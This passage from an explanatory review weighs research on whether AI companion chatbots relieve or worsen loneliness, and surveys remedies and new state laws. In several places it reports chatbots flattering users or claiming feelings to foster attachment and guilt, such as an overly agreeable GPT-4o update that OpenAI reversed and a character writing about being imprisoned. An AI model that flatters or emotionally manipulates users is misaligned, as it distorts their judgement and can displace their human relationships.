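*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. The relief may not last, and it may be less than a person would have provided.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested both points with 296 first-semester university students, since many people are lonely at that stage. For two weeks, one group texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, another texted with "Sam", a chatbot built to be an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before and after.

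Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The drop in the chatbot group was the same as in the journal group. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they texted a student or Sam, so the amount of chatting doesn't explain the difference.

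A lack of warmth doesn't explain it either. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. But students were more likely to respond with empathy when talking to a person. Li thinks that being able to give support makes people feel they matter, and that chatbots don't offer this. That idea is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how much support students could give. A simpler explanation is that another first-year student can become a friend.

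The researchers warn that their study doesn't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier. Sam, the chatbot in the study, did about as well as a journal. But the result means that a chatbot could leave people lonelier by displacing other contact, without harming them directly. A student who spends half an hour with Sam instead of texting a classmate loses whatever the classmate would have done for her, but she loses very little if she would otherwise have watched videos.

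### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for prohibited messages.

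Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt they had more social support, and the gap in daily socialising widened over the two weeks. The two groups worked about the same number of hours. The two-week group's general mood and psychological well-being did not change detectably.

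This is surprising because few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. Most used it mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT must therefore have been replacing more ordinary contact with people. Without it, some participants asked a relative for a recipe or talked through ideas with a colleague. Small exchanges like these can make people feel that they belong, even though nobody starts them to feel less lonely.

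Only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company that AI would otherwise have provided. Others mentioned fewer distractions or more free time, and 42% of the answers described little or no change in people's social lives.

The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day, though one might expect the heaviest users to gain most if AI use causes loneliness. It did depend on how long they had had a ChatGPT account. Long-standing users became less lonely than newer ones when they stopped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more.

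Uneven dropout may have biased the trial's results. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6. The researchers got similar results after correcting for this, but such corrections can't account for unknown reasons for leaving. Participants also knew what they had given up, and someone who believes AI is bad for people may expect to feel better without it and report that they do.

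Oddly, two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, larger than during the trial. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared did not show a significant difference. The two-week group may have kept up the habit of asking other people for things. Or dropout may partly explain the result, since only 442 of the 625 participants took the last survey.

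### Which comes first over a year?

Surveys that follow the same people can at least show what tends to happen first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at least once.

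The researchers then tested whether, when someone became lonelier, their social use of chatbots rose by the next survey, and whether, when their use rose, they were lonelier by the survey after that. They measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

| | Loneliness first, then more chatbot use? | Chatbot use first, then more loneliness? |
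|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

On both measures of loneliness, lonelier people later used chatbots more. Chatbot use was followed by greater loneliness on the single-question measure but not on the broader one. The broader measure is more stable, so it may change too little in four months to show a small effect. But answers to a single question vary more, and a result that appears on only one of two measures is more likely to be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

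Folk told 404 Media that the effects in the two directions were small and about the same size. He advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The researchers asked about some of the obvious ones, including moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that these events were not followed by more chatbot use. That makes them less likely to be a hidden cause, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes, like a best friend getting busy. Dropout is also a concern, since fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

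### Character.AI users

Most people in Folk and Dunn's sample did not use chatbots socially. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied people who did, through a single survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their chatbots in their own words.

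People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, and people who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. This pattern would be expected if people turn to chatbots to make up for missing company, which psychologists call social compensation, but also if using chatbots had led them to lose some of their friends. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from the university where most of the researchers work, goes further than a single survey can support.

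In the same survey, however, people who used Character.AI more intensively overall, for whatever purpose, reported higher well-being. The researchers measured intensity partly by asking whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. The result may simply reflect cheerful people being more enthusiastic about their hobbies.

To get closer to the causes, many of the same researchers surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and that those who used them intensively at the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier. Intensive use was therefore associated with higher well-being in the first study and lower well-being in the second. The studies adjusted for different factors,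 and the second included only people who came back for the follow-up, but a correlation that reverses this easily is weak evidence of how chatbots affect people.

Once the researchers accounted for later use, how intensively people had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. If chatbots did lasting damage, we might expect early heavy users to have lower well-being even if they had since cut down.

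### How much does displacement explain?

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues tested displacement by asking people how much time they spent with others in person. Their mediation analysis multiplied two links to estimate the part of the association that runs through lost company:

indirect association = (use → time with people) × (time with people → well-being)

For intensity of use, this is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. All the figures are in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use therefore spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than average, and this went with a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. Judging by the spread of the individual questions, that is about 0.03 points on the study's seven-point scale. The researchers did the same for two other aspects of use:

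| Aspect of chatbot use | Link to time with people | Link from time with people to well-being | Indirect association | Direct association that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the association between chatbot use and lower well-being, but their results don't seem to support this. For intensity, the indirect part is about 0.02 and the direct part 0.06, so lower in-person contact accounts for a little under a third of the total. The proportion is about the same for the other two aspects. The researchers may have put it this way because the direct part was no longer statistically significant once they included time with people. But most of the association remained, since it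 shrank only from −0.08 to −0.06.

The order of events is also uncertain. The later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in this calculation all come from the second survey. Feeling low may lead a person to stay at home and chat with a character, which would produce the same three numbers even though the cause runs the other way. Chatbot use and well-being had also been measured earlier, but the researchers did not ask about time with people in the first survey, so they can't tell whether anyone's social life had shrunk. People who used chatbots most may have seen less of others all along.

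To check whether timing mattered, the researchers estimated how much people had used chatbots between the two surveys. They had no data from that period, so they averaged each person's answers from the two surveys, trying different weights, and added some random noise. Higher estimated use was associated with lower well-being under every weighting, but the association weakened as the estimate leaned more on the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most, or equally that people use chatbots more when they feel bad.

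Dropout was also high, at 63%. Much of it had nothing to do with chatbots, because about 60% of the original participants had stopped using the website through which the researchers recruited them. But at the start, the people who returned had been less intensive users and had lower well-being than those who dropped out. This makes the raw averages misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this isn't evidence of a steep decline among Character.AI users, because less satisfied people were more likely to come back.

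Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by using people's first answers to estimate how likely each was to return, and including that estimate in their models. This helps with differences that the first survey captured, but not with changes that happened afterwards. Someone who then fell in love, deleted Character.AI and stopped taking paid surveys would be missing from the results, and so would someone who became too withdrawn to respond.

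### How large could the effect be?

The evidence supports causation in both directions, but it comes from different kinds of study. Lonely people do seem to turn to chatbots. Loneliness came before chatbot use on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, but no experiment has properly tested whether one causes the other. Two randomized trials, one that added personal conversations with AI and one that took AI away, support the claim that AI use can make people lonelier. Both also found a change in how much time people spent with others, which is consistent with AI use displacing that time. The smaller trials found no effect, but they could easily have missed one of this size.

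The average effect of AI use on loneliness is probably small. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, half the size researchers usually call small. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who rarely or never used AI. If loneliness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, those percentages imply a gap of about 0.54 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of two weeks without AI.

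The comparison is rough because one study was of children and the other of adults, and two weeks may be too short to undo the effects of years. Still, if AI use contributes about 0.1 to a gap of 0.54, most of the gap must come from lonely people choosing to use AI and from circumstances that lead to both. A parent whose lonely child talks to a chatbot every day would more often be right to look for other causes of the loneliness than to blame the chatbot.

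An average can also hide large effects on a few people, and the trials barely cover the people who cause most concern. No trial assigned anyone to talk with an AI for hours a day. Guingrich and Graziano asked for ten minutes, and the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour. We can't multiply the effect of ten minutes by twelve to get the effect of two hours, because people can find ten minutes in almost any day without losing a friend. Two hours every evening have to replace something, and for the man at the start, it matters a great deal whether they replaced television or choir.

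## Who is harmed and who benefits?

Imagine a trial in which 1,000 people start talking with a companion AI every evening. Three months later, 150 of them are lonelier by two points on a ten-point scale, 300 are less lonely by one point, and 550 haven't changed. The average change is:

(150 × 2 − 300 × 1 + 550 × 0) / 1,000 = 0

The researchers would correctly report that the AI had no average effect on loneliness, although it had made 150 people lonelier.

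An AI that makes some people lonelier and others less lonely can produce the same average loneliness score as an AI that affects no one. The null result that Fang and colleagues found when they compared different kinds of chatbot and conversation could reflect either. How widely people's scores vary can help distinguish the two. Suppose the standard deviation was 2 points at the start, and the AI then raised half of people's scores by 1 point and lowered the other half's by 1 point, regardless of how lonely they already were. The standard deviation would rise to about 2.2, whereas it would stay at 2 if the AI had no effect.

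To find out who is harmed, researchers have to record a trait such as shyness before a trial, then compare the AI's effect on shy and outgoing people. If half the participants are shy, measuring the difference between the two effects as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Most of the evidence on who is at risk therefore comes from interviews and surveys.

### Does an AI amplify what people bring to it?

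*The AI Amplifier Effect* proposes a reason why the same chatbot might help one person and harm another. It draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic or similarly intimate relationships with an AI, recruited mainly on rednote, a Chinese social media platform. Most were women under 35. Their relationships with the AI had lasted between one month and almost five years, and ten of them also had a human partner.

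The researchers argue that an AI partner intensifies whatever emotional state or tendency the user already has. It responds to what the user writes, often with a personality the user designed, so even its disagreements stay within limits the user has accepted. It therefore supports users who want to recover from a bad relationship, but it also makes isolation more comfortable for users who want to avoid people.

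One woman said she had become more selfish and that her friends found her calculating. Her therapist had suggested chatting with an AI to relieve her feelings, but later advised her not to rely on it too much. She couldn't accept this advice because the AI "must be on my side". She had also used an AI to simulate her dog, and now had so little patience for the real one that she wanted to give it up.

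Other cases fit less well. Another woman began by modelling her AI on a violent former partner, then gradually turned it into a "guiding partner". She had been so heartbroken that she contemplated suicide, and now described herself as extremely confident. If the AI had amplified the state she arrived in, she should have got worse. The researchers would say that the AI amplified her existing effort to heal. But they interviewed people only after the relationships had begun, which makes it easy to infer whether someone had wanted to grow or to hide from how they turned out.

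Some participants also changed for the better in some ways and for the worse in others. A man whose classmates had bullied him found his conversations with the AI healing, but he was one of eight people who said they had become less motivated to engage with friends and family. Another of the eight, a woman, said proudly, "I no longer need to rely on any men or friends." The researchers count her remark as empowerment, but her friends might disagree.

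To test the hypothesis, researchers could measure people's moods, randomly assign them an AI companion or none, and measure their moods again some months later. In each group, they would fit a line:

mood after = a + b × mood before

If the AI amplifies moods, b should be larger in the group that had the AI, because people who started low would sink further and people who started high would rise. An equal b would count against the hypothesis, and a smaller b would mean the AI reduces differences in mood, for example by cheering up the saddest people most. The same design could test the version of the hypothesis about intentions if people said beforehand what they wanted from the AI. That version would fail if those seeking refuge from people did as well as those hoping to recover.

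The interviews suggest that the outcome also depends on whether people watch their own use and whether they talk with other users. Some people noticed that they were seeing less of their friends and deliberately spent less time with their AI. Others got an outside view of the relationship from fellow users. One experienced user made a point of contacting people who seemed to have shut themselves away with their AI. The researchers belong to this community, and two of them have tried intimacy with an AI. That helped people speak frankly, but it may also have made the researchers more sympathetic to these relationships, as they acknowledge.

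### Sorting users into groups

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) studied 467 British and American adults who talked with an AI for social purposes, about three-quarters of whom used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. They sorted these people using five ratings: how much they valued the AI's usefulness, how enriching they found the exchange, how in tune with the AI they felt, how far they thought it could have feelings, and how much they felt it overlapped with their own self.

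Their method, latent profile analysis, assumes that the sample is a mixture of several groups, each with its own typical ratings. Software searches for the group sizes and typical ratings that would make everyone's actual answers most probable. It then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group:

P(group | answers) = (group's share × probability of those answers in the group) / (the same product added up over all groups)

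A man who finds his AI very useful but feels no closeness to it might have a 90% chance of belonging to one group and a 10% chance of belonging to another. Researchers choose the number of groups, and because adding groups always improves the fit to the data, they use statistics that penalise extra ones. Six groups scored best on one of these statistics, but Sahandi and Banks kept five because the sixth only split existing groups.

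The table shows average scores for loneliness and for relatedness need satisfaction, which is how much talking with the AI makes people feel close and cared for. Both scores range from 1 to 7.

| Profile | Share of users | Bond with the AI | Loneliness | Need satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | None | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | Weak | 3.40 | 3.05 |
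| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | About average | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | Fairly strong | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | Very strong | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The people with the strongest bonds with an AI were the least lonely, contrary to what many critics would expect. But this group had only about 30 people, and its loneliness differed significantly from that of only two of the other four groups. Group membership accounted for just 4% of the variation in loneliness. It may also be that people with good social lives find it easier to enjoy an AI.

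The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in need satisfaction, partly because the two measures overlap. People who say they feel in tune with their AI will naturally also say that talking with it makes them feel close and cared for.

The five profiles may not be distinct types of people, since latent profile analysis can also divide a continuous range into groups. Sahandi and Banks describe the profiles as points along a continuum. People who felt closer to their AI also valued its usefulness more, so the common division between "tool" users and "companion" users doesn't fit these results well. Even the most bonded group averaged only 3.94 on whether the AI could have feelings, just below the middle of the scale. Like blaked, many people evidently grow attached to an AI without deciding whether it could have feelings.

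The five ratings didn't measure whether people's use was out of control, so the profiles can't be used to identify people with that problem. Sahandi and Banks cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that did include problematic use. It found seven groups, including "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely light", so heavy dependence and loneliness don't always go together.

### Distress in six countries

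*Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, who were asked in autumn 2023 about "chatbot friends" such as Replika. The share of people who used one ranged from 9% in Ireland to 18% in Italy.

| Compared with non-users, users reported | Countries where the link was significant |
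|---|---|
| More psychological distress | All six |
| More loneliness | France, Germany, Italy, Poland |
| Higher self-esteem | France |

The survey does not establish that chatbots raise self-esteem in France. With six separate tests, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone is about 26%, and the survey measured self-esteem with a single question. The lack of a link with loneliness in Ireland is also weak evidence, because only about 50 Irish participants used these chatbots.

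The link with distress is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all six countries. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*, quotes Iina Savolainen, one of the researchers, who thinks that people may turn to chatbots in response to emotional or social difficulties. Distress could equally result from chatbot use. Chatbot use was not related to how often people met others face to face in any of the countries. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots replace time with other people, although users may have cut down on meetings and still see others as often as the average person does.

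### Better for you, worse for your friendships?

A chatbot could also help and harm the same person. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Psychology & Marketing* in which Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tested this idea. They asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Some read about a chatbot with high emotional intelligence, which replied with empathy and emotional language, and others read about a more generic one.

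Students who imagined an empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being but worse social well-being, meaning a weaker connection with the people around them. How close they felt to the chatbot seemed to explain both effects. In another experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real room.

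*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which students predicted how they would feel. The results mainly show that young people believe in this trade-off, not that anyone's mental health improved or friendships suffered. The experiments also compared two chatbots, rather than comparing a chatbot with no chatbot. The measure of psychological well-being included self-esteem along with positive emotions and a sense of purpose, so a higher combined score doesn't show that self-esteem would rise.

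The steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people actually used warm or cold models, detected no such trade-off. It may still exist for people who chat for hours. The researchers began by reading posts from Replika users, one of whom wrote that they hardly had time left to talk to friends or meet them.

### Attachment anxiety

Psychologists describe adults' attachment styles using two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and seek closeness intensely, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and keep their distance (*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, 2026). People low in both are called securely attached.

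An anxious person might come to depend on a chatbot because it always replies right away. If a woman panics when her boyfriend takes three hours to answer a text, talking to an AI could calm her enough to stop checking her phone, or it could make the three hours feel even longer. An avoidant person might instead like being able to close the app whenever a conversation gets too personal.

There is little direct evidence about who is harmed and who benefits. One woman interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* had tested as anxiously attached before she met her AI partner, and believes her attachment style has since become much healthier. The paper calls this a "measurable shift", but reports only her own impression, not a second test. She had been with the AI for just four months. Her case shows that an anxious person can feel helped, but not how often that happens.

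### Age

Latikka and colleagues found that users of these chatbots were younger than non-users in all six countries, which agrees with Pew's American figures. But heavier use among the young doesn't mean that an hour with a chatbot harms a young person more than an older one.

Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, reports on a German survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74. People who regularly chatted with an AI about everyday life or current events were often lonelier and more socially isolated than people who didn't, particularly if they were men or young. Young people may be more easily harmed. Or perhaps lonely young people are more likely than lonely older people to turn to a chatbot, which would make the link stronger among the young even if chatbots affected both ages equally.

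PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes a study of Danish students. The few who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and felt less supported than both non-users and students who used chatbots for practical purposes. They were also more likely to start such conversations when they were lonely or in a bad mood, which suggests that loneliness prompts at least some of the use. This also fits the reports from teenagers on Reddit who used Character.AI less after making friends.

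### The best evidence of benefit

Technology companies have promoted chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. Fortune reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people want more social connection and that chatbots could help. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are the strongest evidence for a limited version of this claim.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a 15-minute activity and measured their loneliness before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

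| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking with an AI they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. But each of those groups had only about 50 people, too few to show that the effects were equal. The researchers also excluded about half of the original 601 participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, although the results held when those people were included.

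In a longer experiment, 314 people talked with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average (d = 0.20). Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. The chatbot therefore seems to have relieved loneliness each day, without the benefit clearly building up. The published version (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) describes "momentary reductions".

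De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three GPT-4 chatbots to see what produced the relief from loneliness. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It did not change significantly with a bot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Feeling heard statistically explained most of the companion's advantage, but the researchers did not vary it separately from the companion's other caring qualities.

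People who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a friendly bot may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that asked about loneliness only after the chat, and the benefit remained. They also report that neither distraction nor the chance to disclose something personal was enough to explain it. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Schoenberger quotes the marketing scholar Hermann, who calls the work "the first rigorous causal evidence" of momentary relief.

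This is compatible with the French trial, in which a month of daily personal conversations left people lonelier, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat and the French researchers measured it over weeks. Loneliness normally pushes people to seek company, so a chat that relieves it one evening may also remove the reason to call a friend. If that is right, the people most likely to gain are those with nobody to call that evening, such as someone housebound or living far from others. The experiments did not test this, because they recruited ordinary online participants who were only moderately lonely.

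### How many studies support each risk factor?

A risk factor is a trait associated with a worse outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. Among the risk factors that critics and researchers mention most, some have much more evidence than others.

| Possible risk factor | Evidence | More than one study? |
|---|---|---|
| Being lonely already | Latikka and colleagues, Bükow, PsyPost, and Folk and Dunn over a year | Yes |
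| Psychological distress | Latikka and colleagues | One survey, in six countries |
| Few close friends or relatives | The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues | One survey |
| Being young | Several surveys find more use, but only Bükow reports a stronger link with loneliness | One survey for the stronger link |
| Being male | Bükow | One survey |
| Using an AI to avoid people | *The AI Amplifier Effect* | One set of interviews |
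| Attachment anxiety | One interviewee, who thinks she improved | No |

Even the best-supported factor, loneliness, mainly predicts who will turn to a chatbot, not who will be worse off for using one. A lonely person has more to lose if the chatbot replaces one of her few friends, but also more to gain if it helps her through a bad night.

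## What reduces the harm?

Making a chatbot less appealing might save one user's friendships but leave another user, who has no friends, with nobody to talk to at night. A remedy can therefore fail by not helping the first user or by harming the second.

### Less flattery

Training models to flatter less should keep people from thinking too well of their own conduct and expecting too much of their friends. A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close to testing this. People who used the neutral AI were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than people who used the sycophantic one, but they did not rate themselves more modestly. A realistic cut in flattery would probably have a smaller effect, because few commercial chatbots are as neutral as the one in the trial.

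Companies have made their models both more and less sycophantic. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI reversed it within days. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Boles notes that GPT-5 also toned down the warmth many people had liked and reportedly felt colder.

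A company that makes its chatbot less flattering or less warm may lose some customers to rivals. In the last experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic AI over two others. Claude's users also gave higher ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, its users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

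The conflict may shrink with time, because people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the warmer models only slightly more engaging after a month. A company that judged its models by fourth-week ratings would have less reason to choose the warmest one. But people with warmer models also grew sadder about losing them, and a company selling subscriptions could profit from that.

### Pointing people towards other people

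A chatbot that encourages users to see their friends should reduce the displacement of human contact. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do this in October 2025, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In one of its sample conversations, a user writes that they prefer talking to AIs. The model answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". But it then asks what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people, which invites the user to continue the conversation.

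OpenAI measured how often replies about emotional reliance met its guidelines before and after the change:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations (507 cases) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated ratings on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 97% acceptable, up from 50% |

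In the automated test, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. The clinicians saw less than half that improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse on emotional reliance than the August version of GPT-5. The two tests may have used different conversations, but the gap suggests the automated test was easier to pass. Clinicians also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time on what counts as a good reply.

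All three figures measure what the model writes, not how users respond. A lonely man who reads that he deserves human company might phone his sister, ignore the advice, or feel that the chatbot is rejecting him too.

OpenAI also now tests new models for emotional reliance before releasing them. It has announced a trusted contact feature, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify when the adult may need support. For high-stakes personal decisions, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh pros and cons. That should make people defer to it less, but it may still affect their values. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots with similar instructions briefly shifted what people considered important.

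### Fewer claims of feeling

Blaked felt guilty because Charlotte wrote about being imprisoned, and some teenagers on Reddit felt guilty for upsetting a character. Stopping a chatbot from claiming to have feelings would remove the cause of this guilt and should weaken attachment more generally.

It is hard to say how much attachment would weaken if chatbots stopped claiming feelings. The relationship-seeking models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also joked and took an interest in the user, and any of these habits could have increased attachment. The most relationship-seeking model put people off. If its claims of human experiences were the reason, a chatbot that stopped claiming feelings but kept its friendly tone might be just as easy to grow attached to.

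### Breaks, limits and habits

Break reminders and time limits are meant to keep chatbots from taking time from sleep, work or other people. ChatGPT shows reminders during long sessions, and California requires one at least every three hours for users a company knows are minors. A teenager who talked to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would never see the three-hour reminder.

A daily cap is harder to ignore. The closest evidence is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But they gave up AI altogether, and they volunteered and were paid. A teenager who reaches a two-hour limit has already used AI for two hours that day and may resent the interruption.

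Users can also change their own habits. They can ask the AI what the other person in a quarrel might be thinking instead of asking who was right. They can write their own messages to people close to them, which makes them less likely to disown something they sent. They can use the AI less when they notice that they are seeing less of their friends. Couples can consult a chatbot together, so that each can correct the other's version of events.

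The evidence for these habits comes mostly from interviews, such as Wan and Hwang's, with people who chose to adopt them. Someone who notices that she is neglecting her friends may already be less at risk than someone who does not.

### What the laws require

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition leaves out customer service bots, most voice-activated speakers and video game characters that can discuss only the game. It could cover a general assistant, because it does not depend on how a company markets its product.

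The law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and for directing users at risk to crisis services. For users they know are minors, they must add the break reminders and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

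On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought the bill might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots.

In September 2026 Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. OpenAI supported the law.

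New York has had a companion law since November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Several of them correspond to processes that researchers have studied:

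| Feature banned for minors | What the ban acts on | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or sycophancy | Self-image and expectations of friends | Without flattery, people were slightly more satisfied with their social lives |
| Suggesting that it is human or has emotions, or that it has a personal relationship with the user | Attachment | A relationship-seeking manner increased attachment over a month |
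| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | Disclosure | Personal questions increased disclosure, but closeness only indirectly |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Deference and guilt | An AI's verdict changed how right people felt in a quarrel |
| Using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | The sense of being known | Memory made no detectable difference to closeness over five days |

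The ban on memory has the weakest support, and it could backfire. If a 15-year-old mentioned harming herself one night, the ban, read literally, would stop a chatbot from taking that into account the next day. The studies in the table recruited mostly adults, so they are only a rough guide to how the bans will affect children.

The law covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, unless a company offers it solely for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the definition is not limited to products sold as companions, though no court has yet applied it to any other kind. A company that wants to offer the banned features to adults must first check their age, and it cannot rely on a user's word that he is over 18. Companies that don't check ages must remove the features for everyone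 in the state. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a boy his essay is good might be flattering him or marking his essay. The Business Council, a business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo against an earlier version of the bill, that the bill would effectively shut minors out of tools they use for learning. That seems exaggerated for a homework helper that can keep to the facts, but a cautious company might still find it cheaper to turn teenagers away.

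By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of consumer chatbot law, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Shutting minors out

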